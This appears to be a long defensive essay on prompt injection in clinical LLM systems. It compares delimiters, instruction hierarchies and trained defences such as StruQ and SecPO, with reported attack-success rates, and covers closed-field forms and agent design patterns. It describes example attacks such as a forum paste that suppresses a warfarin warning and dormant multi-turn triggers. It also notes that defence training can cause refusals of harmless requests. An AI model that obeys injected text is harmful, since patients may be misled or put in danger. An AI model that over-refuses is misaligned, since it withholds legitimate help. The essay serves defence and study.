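Applications used to build queries in SQL, a database language, by joining their own text to whatever a visitor typed. A visitor who typed SQL into a name box could make the database reveal or delete its records. Parameterised queries prevent this by having the application send the query with placeholders and the visitor's values separately. The database works out which operations to perform from the query text alone and only stores the values or compares them with other values, so nothing a visitor types can add an operation.

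A clinic can safely store a patient's answer with a parameterised query, whatever the answer contains, because the database fixes the query's operations before it sees the values. Injection becomes possible again when software puts that answer into a prompt. A language model has no separate stage for fixing its operations, and it computes each token from the instructions and the answer together. The answer also has to affect the output, because a note that did not depend on it would be useless.

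For this reason, David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they cannot repair an LLM and should limit what it can do when tricked. In his view, marking data and training models to favour instructions make attacks harder but do not prevent them. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

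How much harder these measures make an attack is an empirical question, and the answer changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026.

### Delimiters and repeated instructions

A developer can use delimiters to mark where the untrusted text begins and ends, and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. Delimiters take almost no effort to add, but an attacker who learns a fixed delimiter can include the closing mark in a letter, so that everything after it appears to come from the developer.

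Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, pick a pair of delimiters at random for every request. Suppose the list holds n pairs and an attacker who knows the list guesses one. The chance of success is

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

where p is the chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess. With 100 pairs and p at 5%, P is 5.95%. Lengthening the list shrinks the first term, but P can never fall below p. Random delimiters defeat guessing, and they leave text that persuades the model without closing any delimiter.

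In tests with 1,200 attacks on an assistant that summarised text, fewer than 2% succeeded on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 8.17% succeeded on Llama 3 and 4.28% on DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues state that the method blocks over 98% of attacks across models, which is not true of Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. They found that long delimiters with explicit words such as BEGIN and END worked best, while emoji worked poorly. The attack methods came from earlier work, so the tests give little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

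Another simple measure is to repeat the task after the untrusted text, so that the last thing the model reads comes from the developer. AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, includes this as an option. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) turned it on in *SecPO*, and Qwen3.6-27B with no other defence still carried out 26.9% of the injected tasks. They did not report a run without the repetition, so its effect is unknown.

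### The instruction hierarchy

Model developers can also train a model to rank its sources. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this instruction hierarchy in 2024. In its current form, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, which outrank tool output. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets. Let B be the set of responses that the higher-ranking instructions allow, and C the set that the next instruction allows:

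new B = B ∩ C if B and C overlap; otherwise B stays as it was

Suppose the system message asks for a half-page note with an urgency rating. If a letter asks for two pages, no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the letter. But if the letter asks for a rating of "non-urgent", a half-page note can include that rating, so under the rule the model should comply. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) likewise describes the original training as teaching models to follow compatible requests and ignore conflicting ones. A well-trained model may reject the letter's request anyway, but the rule does not require it to. The developer has to create the conflict by stating in the system message that nothing in a record or letter counts as an instruction.

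The ranking can also give a patient's text too much authority. Developers normally put that text in a user message, which outranks tool output. A paragraph that a patient copies from a health forum would therefore outrank a hospital record retrieved by a tool.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. During training, a second model kept writing new messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rules. The share of responses that respected the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. Science scores did not change, and mathematics scores barely changed. The trained model's win rate against the older model o1 on everyday questions fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

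A developer who rents a model cannot train it this way, and writing the ranking into the template is a poor substitute. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little in an earlier benchmark. Rankings with more levels are also unreliable. A clinic might want to rank its own record first, then the patient, then a relative, then an outside letter. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), the best of 13 models correctly handled only 42.7% of tasks with many levels, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

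### StruQ and its successors

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is the closest attempt at a parameterised query for language models. The application supplies the instructions and the data as separate inputs. A front end joins them using reserved tokens that appear nowhere else, and deletes any copy of those tokens from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because deleting one copy can form another. For example, deleting "END" from "EENDND" leaves "END".

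The method also trains the model on examples, more than half of which are ordinary. In the rest, the data contains an extra instruction, sometimes preceded by a fake answer, and the correct response ignores that instruction. The interface resembles a parameterised query, but the model still reads a single sequence, and only its training makes it treat the prompt and the data differently.

StruQ cut the success rate of handwritten attacks on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B from as high as 96% to at most 2%. When a second model repeatedly rewrote the attack, the rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. An attack that used the model's internal calculations still succeeded more than half the time on both. Answer quality, measured by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's, went from 67.2% to 67.6% on Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% on Mistral.

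SecAlign, the next method from the same group, shows the model two answers to each attacked input, one to the real task and one to the injected task, and trains it to prefer the first. It seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly until *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a larger model with tools. Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without the defence and 6.2% with it. The training had always put the injection at the end, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's real request. Placing injections at the start as well, and using the model's own answers as training examples, restored most of the lost performance. With the resulting method, Meta-SecAlign, none of that model's utility scores fell by more than 2.7 percentage points.

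Other researchers found similar side effects. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), SecAlign, which was not designed for reasoning models, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 80.4 to 75.6. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links this kind of training to refusals of harmless requests and worse answers on clean inputs. In a clinic, a model that had learned to treat anything phrased as a command as a possible attack might drop an instruction the patient may need, such as "return if the pain gets worse", from a discharge letter.

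Two methods from 2026 start from an exact version of the premise that slot contents are data:

P(answer | letter with injection) = P(answer | same letter without it)

A hospital cannot compute the right-hand side for a real letter, because it does not know which words, if any, are the injection. A researcher who adds the injection during training still has the clean letter and can give it to the original model. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses that model to grade each token of an answer to the attacked letter. This helps when an answer does both the real task and the injected one, since the training can discourage only the part that follows the injection.

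SecPO keeps SecAlign's pairs of answers but corrects a flaw in the training. SecAlign penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour on attacked inputs, even though the original model obeyed the attacker. SecPO instead penalises drift from the original model's behaviour on clean inputs. It also trains on stronger injections, using the best of 240 attempts for each example.

The table compares versions of Qwen3.6-27B under two attacks that adapt to the model. In one, researchers train an attacking model and give it 10 tries per case. In the other, a model searches through up to 800 wordings.

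| Version | Trained attacker, 10 tries | Search, 800 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.1% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 86.7% |
| SecPO | 1.8% | 13.3% |

SecOPD looked strong in August 2026, when Peng and colleagues reported the 9.0%. Two months later, Chen and colleagues reported in their SecPO paper that the search attack broke SecOPD in most cases. SecPO's 13.3% could also rise under a new attack.

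Even so, SecPO is an advance, and it weakens the claim that a model can contribute little to its own security. With SecPO, the average score on six general benchmarks went from 88.9% to 89.1%. On a large set of tasks with tools, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the undefended model. In one task, the model had to diagnose a simulated patient, and the injected text asked for a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The SecPO model gave the reference diagnosis of internal haemorrhoids, while the Meta-SecAlign version gave nonspecific proctitis. SecPO still failed in 12.3% of the 481 tasks in which the injection resembled the real task.

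Average scores can also hide errors. Peng and colleagues read 46 answers to mathematics problems that the original model had solved and the SecOPD version had not. In 20 of them, the SecOPD version had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled the final answer, even though its overall score on that test had risen. None of these benchmarks covers clinical notes, so a hospital would need to check for such errors itself.

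Separation can also become less effective during a conversation. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested instructions that lie dormant until a later message triggers them. Meta-SecAlign-70B blocked all of them when they first arrived as data, but 11.8% succeeded at a later turn. By then the text was part of the conversation history, and the trigger was a harmless message from the user. An intake interview with follow-up questions has the same multi-turn structure.

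### What gets through a free-text slot

All these methods rely on software that can already distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. A fixed template provides that distinction, because the developer knows which words are constant and which came from a slot. Chen and colleagues exclude malicious users from the scope of Meta-SecAlign because they treat the user's request as trusted. In the intake assistant, the only trusted request is the template, so the clinic could label the patient's answers as data, as well as the letters.

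A fixed template on a secure server is enough to stop a patient from rewriting the task, deleting a warning or changing the order of the instructions. If text inserted into its slots is properly neutralised, the template also prevents text in a letter from being passed off as a system message. If the template has no slots for user input, the user cannot inject instructions directly.

A free-text slot can still contain plain requests for the model to do something else, whether a patient types them, an outside clinic includes them in a letter, or an earlier note repeats them. Delimiters and training make the model less likely to comply, but how much less depends on the model and the attacker's persistence. They don't protect against false clinical content, such as an invented ECG, because it contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

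## Replacing free text with closed fields

A clinic can avoid the problem of free text by using closed fields, which accept only values from a list or numeric range that the developer has set, such as a menu of drugs. If every slot in a fixed template is a closed field, users can only choose among prompts that the developer wrote. Only a template with no slots would limit input more strictly.

### Counting the possible prompts

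Write the finished prompt as T(v₁, …, vₙ), where T is the template and each value vᵢ comes from a finite list Vᵢ. The number of possible prompts is the product of the list sizes:

N = |V₁| × |V₂| × … × |Vₙ|

Suppose a hospital's medicines page asks for one of 100 drugs, one of 8 age bands, one of 3 pregnancy statuses, and a yes or no for each of 10 symptoms. Then

N = 100 × 8 × 3 × 2¹⁰ = 2,457,600

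A single 200-character text box allows far more possible inputs than the form. With the 95 printable characters of an English keyboard, it can hold about 10³⁹⁵ different strings. Measured in bits, where one bit is one yes-or-no choice, the form allows about 21 bits of choice and the text box about 1,314. Three typed characters allow about 20 bits, nearly as many as the whole form.

The form is secure because the developer wrote every entry, not because it allows few possible inputs. A menu with only two entries would still be dangerous if one of them were an injection. The form has 131 entries (100 drugs, 8 age bands, 3 pregnancy statuses and 20 yes/no answers), which one person can read in a few minutes. Each of the 2.4 million possible prompts consists of the template and some of those entries, so users cannot add their own text. The form is also small enough for software to run every combination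 through the model before release.

The argument holds for any model. An attacker may get past a model's training by rewording the injection, but can't reword the values in a closed field, because each has one fixed wording. Even a model that obeyed every instruction it read would therefore read only instructions from the developer.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, use the same reasoning to decide what one model may safely pass to another. They allow whole numbers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted, because none of these can express a command. They also limit the number of values in a series, to prevent what they call decoding attacks. They don't explain the danger, but a series of 50 numbers between 0 and 127 could encode a 50-character sentence in ASCII, and a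 capable model might decode it. A numeric field therefore needs a range, and a question that allows several answers needs a maximum number of answers.

### Conditions for a closed form

The argument fails if any part of the prompt comes from somewhere else, so the developer has to meet three conditions:

- The server checks every value.
- The developer writes every label that the model reads.
- No other channel brings outside text into the context.

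Even if a web page offers only a menu, the server has to compare each value with its own list and reject everything else, because anyone can edit the request that the browser sends and put a paragraph where the drug should be. In ordinary software, this comparison takes one line of code and gives the same result every time. Some developers instead leave the check to the model by writing the permitted values into the prompt. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tested such restrictions, for example by telling models to refuse any web address outside an approved list. The restrictions held against four kinds of direct attack on every model tested. The paper still classes them as a guardrail rather than a security boundary, because models from different vendors vary in how reliably they apply such instructions.

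The browser should send only a code, such as 17, and the server should look up the matching label, "warfarin", in its own table. This keeps the labels under the developer's control. If the browser sends both the code and the label, an attacker can put malicious instructions in the label and still pass a check on the code.

The third condition rules out letters, search results and anything else written outside the development team, but it permits guideline text that the developer chose in advance. If the same approved passage about warfarin always accompanies drug 17, it is effectively part of the template.

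### Free text in fields that look closed

Many inputs seem to meet these conditions and don't.

| Input | How outside text gets in | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Other, please specify" | The user types in the box | Send the model only the code for "other" and show the text to a clinician |
| Patient's name | The patient or a clerk types it | Leave it out, and have software add it to the finished note |
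| File name | Whoever made the file chose it | Have software number the files |
| Comment in a structured record | Staff or an outside clinic wrote it | Copy only chosen numbers and codes |
| Display name of a drug code | The sending system supplies it | Look up the code in the hospital's own table |
| Uploaded scan | The image may contain words | Keep it out of the context |
| Chat history | It contains earlier free text | Start a new context for each request |

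Whether a question has an "other" box can depend on a single setting. HL7 publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the main standard for exchanging health records, which also covers questionnaires. HL7's *Questionnaire answer constraint codes* give the developer three options for a question with listed answers. One permits only the listed values, another also permits free text, and the third permits any value of the question's data type, which for a text question means free text. Two forms could therefore show the same list of symptoms on screen when only one of them accepts free text.

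An "other" option can stay closed if the model receives only its code. In *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, researchers gave models patient data as numbers, with a key in which, for example, hospital unit 4 meant "Other". The models performed no differently when the researchers rewrote the codes as ordinary sentences, so coded input did not reduce accuracy, at least on that task.

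FHIR records cause more trouble because people easily mistake "structured" for "closed". FHIR stores each item, such as a patient, a blood result or a prescription, as a typed document called a resource. A blood result can contain a number, a unit and a standard code for the test, but also a free-text comment. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) points out that hospitals routinely add their own fields and use different terminologies for the same clinical facts. Software that copies whole resources into a prompt will eventually copy a field its developer has never seen. It should instead copy only the fields it needs, each specified by name.

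A coded field can contain free text too. FHIR usually stores a code with a display name, and the system that sends the record supplies both. An outside clinic could send the correct code for paracetamol but put a sentence addressed to the model in the display name, and a check of the code alone would not catch it.

Published designs show how easily such text can reach the model. *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs* (2025) describes a template with lines for the patient's name, conditions and medications, all filled from a FHIR server. Nothing in the design restricts what text the name line can contain. An earlier system, *LLM on FHIR* (2024), gives the model the patient resource from the start of every conversation. Both systems have good reasons to use the record, and their designers did not present them as closed. A hospital that adopted either for its structured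 data would still need to close the text fields.

Buttons that hide a free-text slot, like the one for explaining a letter, are also used in practice. Penda Health, which runs 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, built an assistant called AI Consult into its record system. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* explains that the clinician presses one button and picks one of four fixed prompts, which the software sends to GPT-4 along with documented material from the patient's record. That material may include free text.

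Scans have no closed version, because nobody can list the permitted images in advance. A hospital could have a separate model convert each scan or letter into fields, but that model would still read untrusted content. Chat history is easier to handle. If a model has only received closed inputs, its earlier answers contain no outsider's words, and software can safely return them to the context as long as nobody has edited them. The answers may still contain mistakes, which the model could repeat.

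### A bedside system with no free text

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, a research system for cardiac intensive care that comes close to a fully closed design. Every five minutes, software turns data from monitors, laboratories and the record into 86 numbers for each patient. Three prediction models, none of them a language model, use these numbers to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. If the risk passes a threshold, the software prompts Claude to write a three-sentence alert and saves it in the patient's chart.

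Claude therefore does not influence whether an alert goes out. Its system prompt is fixed when the hospital installs the software. The rest of the prompt contains the risk score, the threshold and the five inputs that contributed most to the score. A table written by the developer turns each input's internal name into a readable label, such as "systolic bp rate". A 12-character code computed from the patient's identifier replaces the identifier.

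Boulanger argues that this makes the system structurally immune to prompt injection, because third-party text cannot reach the model. The argument is sound for the version he built. The design also prevents stored injection, since the prompt never includes notes and a saved alert cannot return as an instruction. But he reports no attack tests, so the claim depends on the design being implemented as described.

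The full design would be harder to keep closed because it adds vital signs, laboratory results and a list of current medicines, with dose, route and frequency, to the tested version's prompt. Boulanger specifies that every field will be numeric or come from a controlled vocabulary. For the medicines, the software would have to build each line from codes and ignore the display names and any written dosing instructions in the FHIR record.

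A closed design also makes the model entirely dependent on the developer's labels. Boulanger generated 180 alerts from past patients' data and found two faults in the code that wrote the labels. The code described every change in a laboratory value as "rising", so Claude received a falling troponin, which suggests that damage to the heart is easing, labelled as rising. The code also removed the markers that distinguished measurements of the patient from facts about their care. As a result, time since admission to intensive care could appear under "Top physiological drivers", and it was the largest contributor to the score in 38% of the 180 cases. Boulanger has since corrected the labels but has not repeated the evaluation. No attacker was involved, and the model could not have detected the troponin mistake from the prompt.

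### AnemiaCare HD

*A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework* (Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2025) describes AnemiaCare HD, a system developed at the Mayo Clinic to recommend treatment for anaemia in patients on haemodialysis. It has a smaller set of inputs and gives more consequential advice. These patients often receive intravenous iron and an erythropoiesis-stimulating agent (ESA), a drug that makes the body produce more red blood cells. Too little treatment leaves them anaemic, and frequent dose changes can make their haemoglobin swing above and below the target.

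The system, which runs on a GPT model, asks for six values in a fixed order.

| Input | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 5 to 15 g/dL |
| Weekly rate of change in haemoglobin | −2.0 to +2.0 g/dL |
| Direction of the trend | Increasing or decreasing |
| Transferrin saturation, a measure of available iron | 0 to 60% |
| Ferritin, a measure of stored iron | 50 to 2,000 ng/mL |
| Current weekly ESA dose | 0 to 200 mcg |

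If haemoglobin and its rate of change are recorded to one decimal place and the other numbers are whole, these ranges allow about 198 billion combinations, or 38 bits. Nobody could read all the resulting prompts, but none of them contains a sentence written by the user.

The researchers tested the system on simulated cases, about a third of which were designed to be difficult, such as those combining very high ferritin with low transferrin saturation. With a loosely structured prompt, only 96 of 300 recommendations (32%) matched the hospital's protocol. Most of the errors were wrong changes to the ESA dose. Some were dangerous, such as continuing the drug when haemoglobin was above 12.5 g/dL or giving iron when ferritin was above 1,200 ng/mL. Other recommendations changed the dose less than two weeks after the previous change.

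The researchers then rewrote the prompt to include explicit rules for ESA and iron doses, the two-week minimum between changes, safety warnings and a fixed format for the answer. If a value was missing, out of range or inconsistent with the others, the system requested clarification or a clinician's review. All 300 recommendations in the second phase matched the protocol.

This is a large improvement, but closed inputs probably account for little of it. The researchers changed six things at once, including giving the model the rules they used to mark its answers. They counted a clinically reasonable dose as a deviation if it differed from the protocol, so a model without the exact rules was bound to score badly. The fairest reading is that a model followed a precise protocol when given that protocol and complete data, in 300 simulated cases that did not use real patients' data.

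No published study has tested AnemiaCare HD or MedROAD V3 against an attack. Both evaluations measured accuracy on legitimate inputs, so even a perfect score would not show how the systems handle other inputs. AnemiaCare HD may well be vulnerable to them. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues write that the model itself checked whether the inputs were complete and plausible, and their public version is a customised ChatGPT that people use through an ordinary chat box. In that version, the six closed fields appear to be instructions to the model rather than limits that a server enforces. A hospital could fix this by putting a real form in front of the model.

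### Whether a conventional program would do as well

A language model may not be needed when the input is six numbers and a fixed protocol decides the answer. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues give an example in which haemoglobin is 8.7 g/dL and falling by 0.3 a week, transferrin saturation is 18% and ferritin is 150 ng/mL. The correct answer is to raise the ESA dose by 10 mcg and give five 200 mg doses of iron. A conventional program could reach that answer with four comparisons and would give the same answer every time. Prompt injection could not affect it because it does not interpret language.

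Writing the program would also expose gaps in the protocol. The paper's iron rules do not cover a patient whose transferrin saturation is 18% and ferritin is 500 ng/mL. A programmer would notice the missing case and ask a kidney specialist, while a language model might fill it in without asking.

Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues accept that a conventional rule engine could encode their rules. They argue that the model adds explanations in a clinician's language, helps users supply complete data through conversation, and would be easier to extend to other diseases. Conversation is hard to combine with closed fields, because a user who can type free text can also type an injection. Explanations are a better reason to use a model, though for a short protocol a developer could write an explanation for each rule.

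Dialysis centres already use a conventional alternative, the Anemia Control Model, a machine-learning program for ESA and iron dosing that has run in more than 100 centres since 2013. *Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence* reports that observational studies linked it to 25% less ESA use and a 12% lower hospitalisation rate. Such studies cannot prove that the program caused these improvements, but AnemiaCare HD has no patient outcomes to compare.

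Conventional software can also do reasonably well with symptoms. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* tested four commercial checkers on 51 written cases, 14 of them emergencies. Ada, one of the four, recognised 13 of the 14 emergencies and correctly treated 33 or 34 of the other 37 cases as non-urgent, depending on who entered the case. On average, the four recognised about 77% of emergencies, which would be too low for a clinic to rely on. The result therefore supports testing a conventional program first rather than assuming it will be good enough.

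Where the developer cannot write every answer in advance, the case for a language model is stronger. The medicines page has 2.4 million combinations, and a model can produce a readable explanation for each, in several languages if necessary. MedROAD V3 allows a small direct comparison, because ordinary software fills in a standard alert when Claude is unavailable. In one example, the standard alert named a blood pressure reading as a main reason for the high risk, although that reading had lowered the risk score. Claude named the two inputs that had raised the score most. A programmer could fix the standard alert by excluding inputs that lower the score, so this is only weak evidence that the model is necessary.

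### What patients lose without free text

A closed form can record only what its developer expected. CTCAE, the cancer side-effect scale behind MPIB's upper severity grades, has 837 terms, including laboratory findings. PRO-CTCAE, a version that patients fill in themselves, covers about 10% of them in plain language. *Obtaining Patient-Reported Outcome Data via a Home Patient Monitoring App* criticises PRO-CTCAE for leaving many symptoms that patients or their carers could detect out of its 80 entries, and for asking only about the past seven days, which is too slow for a symptom that needs immediate treatment.

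Researchers who use such forms often add a text box for this reason. In *Feasibility and acceptability of electronic symptom surveillance with clinician feedback*, men having chemotherapy for prostate cancer answered 41 questions about 22 side effects, chosen to suit their treatments, and the form still had a space for anything else. Patients with less predictable problems may have trouble even knowing where to start. *Examining GP online consultation in a primary care setting* notes that some patients of a British online service struggled to find the option that best matched their symptoms.

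Closed questions can also push people into wrong answers. *Dutch translation and linguistic validation* reports that, in tests of the Dutch version of PRO-CTCAE, seven patients disliked questions that assumed they had a symptom. "This question assumes I experience the symptom, but I don't", one of them said. Such a patient may choose the lowest severity just to reach the next page, and the model then receives a report of a mild symptom that does not exist. Options such as "not applicable" and "not sure" reduce this risk without allowing free text again.

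Translators can check a closed form once, and every patient then gets the same wording. In the first round of the Dutch tests, 97 of 100 patients completed the form without help, and the other three needed help because of pain or physical limitations. But a patient whose language is not on the menu cannot use the form, while many language models could have understood a typed answer in that language. There is less evidence about literacy. The prostate cancer study admitted only men who could read, write and speak Danish, so its results cannot show how well such a form works for people who read poorly.

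Forms also have some advantages for patients. *Cancer Clinical Trial Patients’ Perceptions of Reporting Adverse Events* cites a study in which more patients reported more side effects when they answered a structured questionnaire than when they had to volunteer the information. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* found that a form filled in before a GP appointment uncovered sensitive problems that patients might not otherwise have mentioned. That comparison was between writing and speaking, so it does not show that menus work better than text boxes.

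A developer can reduce the loss by adding options, though this somewhat weakens the security argument. If the medicines page asked about 80 symptoms instead of 10, there would be about 3 × 10²⁷ possible prompts, far too many for software to test, but a person would still have only 271 entries to read, up from 131. A longer form tires patients, however, and some will still find nothing that fits, so the form needs an option that sends them to a nurse. If a tenth of patients choose it, the lists are too short or the task is unsuitable for a closed form.

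### Permitted answers that are false

A server can check whether an answer is on the list, but not whether it is true. On the medicines page, only one of the 2,457,600 possible combinations of answers is correct for a particular patient, but all of them pass the check. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from the attacks they try to stop, because a false value leaves the model's task unchanged.

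Someone who wants a particular result can exploit this without technical skill. If the page refuses advice to pregnant users, a pregnant woman can go back and choose "not pregnant". A patient who wants an earlier appointment can tick "chest pain". Closed fields may make such attempts easier, because the menu shows every answer and the user can keep changing one until the result changes. The server can record these changes and show them to a clinician, though an honest patient who corrects a mistake will look the same.

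False answers to online questionnaires have been a problem for British pharmacies even without language models. Customers could get weight-loss drugs online by completing a questionnaire or sending photographs, so people of healthy weight or with a history of eating disorders could obtain them by giving false answers. In January 2025 a coroner issued a report aimed at preventing future deaths that concerned a "tick box" online questionnaire, according to the law firm CMS's *Increased regulation of high risk and weight loss medication*. The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, published stricter guidance the next month. GPhC's *Survey on guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) emphasises that an online questionnaire alone is not a suitable basis for prescribing some medicines. BBC News' *Pharmacies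 require stricter weight-loss jab checks* reported that, for weight-loss drugs, pharmacies would need a video or in-person consultation to verify the patient's body mass index, along with information from medical records.

Honest users also enter wrong values. AnemiaCare HD's limits would reject a haemoglobin of 87 from a nurse who left out the decimal point in 8.7, but they would accept 12.7 typed in place of 10.7. The protocol would then stop a drug whose dose it might otherwise have raised.

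## Accepting free text but confining it

Some patients have problems that no menu lists, so a clinic that wants to hear from every patient has to accept free text. It can still control where that text goes. The guiding principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is that untrusted text must not trigger a consequential action. They assume that a model may obey any injection it reads, so conventional software has to provide the protection by deciding which model reads which text and what happens to the answer.

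"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections", published in June 2025, describes six patterns. Each gives up some flexibility, because the researchers doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose assistant reliably secure with current models.

### Six design patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model only matches each request to an action on a fixed list. If a patient types that Thursday's scan clashes with work, the model picks "reschedule" and software opens the booking page. The model never receives the action's output, so injected text in the booking system can't reach it. An injection in the patient's own message can make the model pick a different action but can't create a new one. It also can't change the reply, unless a model writes the reply with the message still in its context. The main drawback is that developers have to foresee every request.

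The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read tool results only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to summarise a new letter and save the summary. The model plans to fetch the letter, summarise it and save the result, and software refuses any other call. An injection in the letter therefore can't book an appointment or send an email. It can still change the summary, because the plan fixes which tools the model calls but not what it writes. The details of a permitted call can also be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could lead a file assistant with only search and move commands to copy private files to a shared drive. An injection in the user's request can change the plan itself.

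The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which returns a tightly limited result. To find which of 40 imported letters mention a blood thinner, a hospital could have 40 isolated copies each answer yes or no about one letter, then have software list the letters marked yes. An injection in one letter can falsify the answer for that letter but not for the other 39. The attacker could have achieved the same by writing a false letter, so the injection gives them little extra power.

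In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model receives the trusted request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which cannot use tools or take actions. Its answer goes into a variable, which the privileged model can pass on by name without seeing the contents. A conventional program called the orchestrator substitutes the real text when it carries out the tool call. For instance, the privileged model might send the variable SUMMARY to a doctor named in the trusted request. An injection couldn't change the recipient, but it could still change the summary the doctor reads.

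In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. The program might go through the week's letters, ask a quarantined model whether each one mentions a new medicine, and add those that do to a pharmacist's list. A program can do more complicated work than a list of tool calls. A letter can influence which branch runs and what text passes through the program, but it can't add a step.

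The context-minimisation pattern removes untrusted text from the context before the model writes its final answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model first turns the customer's message into a database query. Software then deletes the message, and the model writes the quote from the query's results alone. The customer's text can still distort the query, but this pattern, unlike plan-then-execute, offers some protection against a malicious user.

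The clinic's intake assistant performs the same steps for every patient, so a developer could write its plan by hand rather than trust a model to make one. The model that writes the note would then have no tools, so no letter could make it act. But a letter could still influence the wording of the note, which the clinician relies on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' two medical cases deal with this problem.

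### The medication-leaflet chatbot

The first case is a chatbot that answers patients' questions from the leaflets supplied with medicines. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trust the leaflets, because the industry is heavily regulated, and treat the patient as the possible attacker. The harm they consider is mostly legal. In some countries the chatbot might not be allowed to discuss competitors' products or use anything outside the leaflet, so even telling a patient to ask a doctor could break the rules. The chatbot also must not answer "no" when a patient asks about nausea if the leaflet mentions a slight chance of it.

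One design has the model write an answer and cite the passages that support it. Patients can then check the answer, but the model still writes every sentence with the patient's message in its context. An injection could therefore make the model write a forbidden statement beside a genuine citation, and the answer may be wrong even without an attack.

The other design uses the model only to find relevant passages in the leaflet, and shows the patient only those passages. This works best if the model returns passage numbers and software copies the text, because a model retyping the leaflet could change a word. An injection then can't make the chatbot mention a competitor or invent a reassurance, since every sentence the patient sees comes from the manufacturer.

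An injected instruction can still affect which sentences appear. Suppose passage 4 of a painkiller's leaflet warns people who take warfarin not to use it, and passage 11 gives the dose. A woman on warfarin asks whether she can take the painkiller for back pain, and pastes in a paragraph from a health forum that includes an instruction to treat only dosing information as relevant. The model returns passage 11, so she sees an accurate dose in the manufacturer's own words and no warning. Citations would not have alerted her to the omission, because they only show where the displayed text came from.

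Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that users could suppress contraindications in this way. A developer can prevent this by having software display the contraindications whatever the model selects. Patients would have more to read, but no message could remove them.

They also suggest a friendlier version, in which a model summarises the selected passages without seeing the question. The patient's injection can't reach that model, which reads only leaflet text. However, the patient no longer sees the manufacturer's words, and a summary can omit a warning.

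### The diagnosis intermediary

In the second case, a patient describes symptoms to a model, which summarises them and searches a medical database. If the database has no suitable answer, the model sends the summary to a doctor. The model then explains the database's answer or the doctor's diagnosis to the patient in plain language. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worry that a patient could make the model attribute something false or offensive to the doctor.

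They propose three changes, which alter what the model reads when it writes the explanation.

| Design | What the model reads | What an injection in the patient's message can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Message, symptom summary and diagnosis | Change the explanation directly |
| Message removed | Symptom summary and diagnosis | Change the explanation if the summary repeats the injection |
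| Message and summary removed | Diagnosis only | Change the summary that goes to the doctor or database |
| Summary in closed fields | Closed fields and diagnosis | Put wrong values in the fields |

Removing the message is not enough, because the model may have copied an instruction from it into the summary. A doctor reading the summary would probably notice an obvious instruction, though an attacker can hide text in characters that don't show on a screen. If the summary goes to the database instead, nobody reads it, so even an obvious instruction would go unnoticed.

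Removing the summary as well protects the explanation, as long as the diagnosis is trustworthy. But the explanation can then no longer respond to what the patient said. If a man mentions that his father died of a heart attack, the model can't address that worry when it explains his diagnosis. The doctor also still bases the diagnosis on a summary that the patient's text could have changed.

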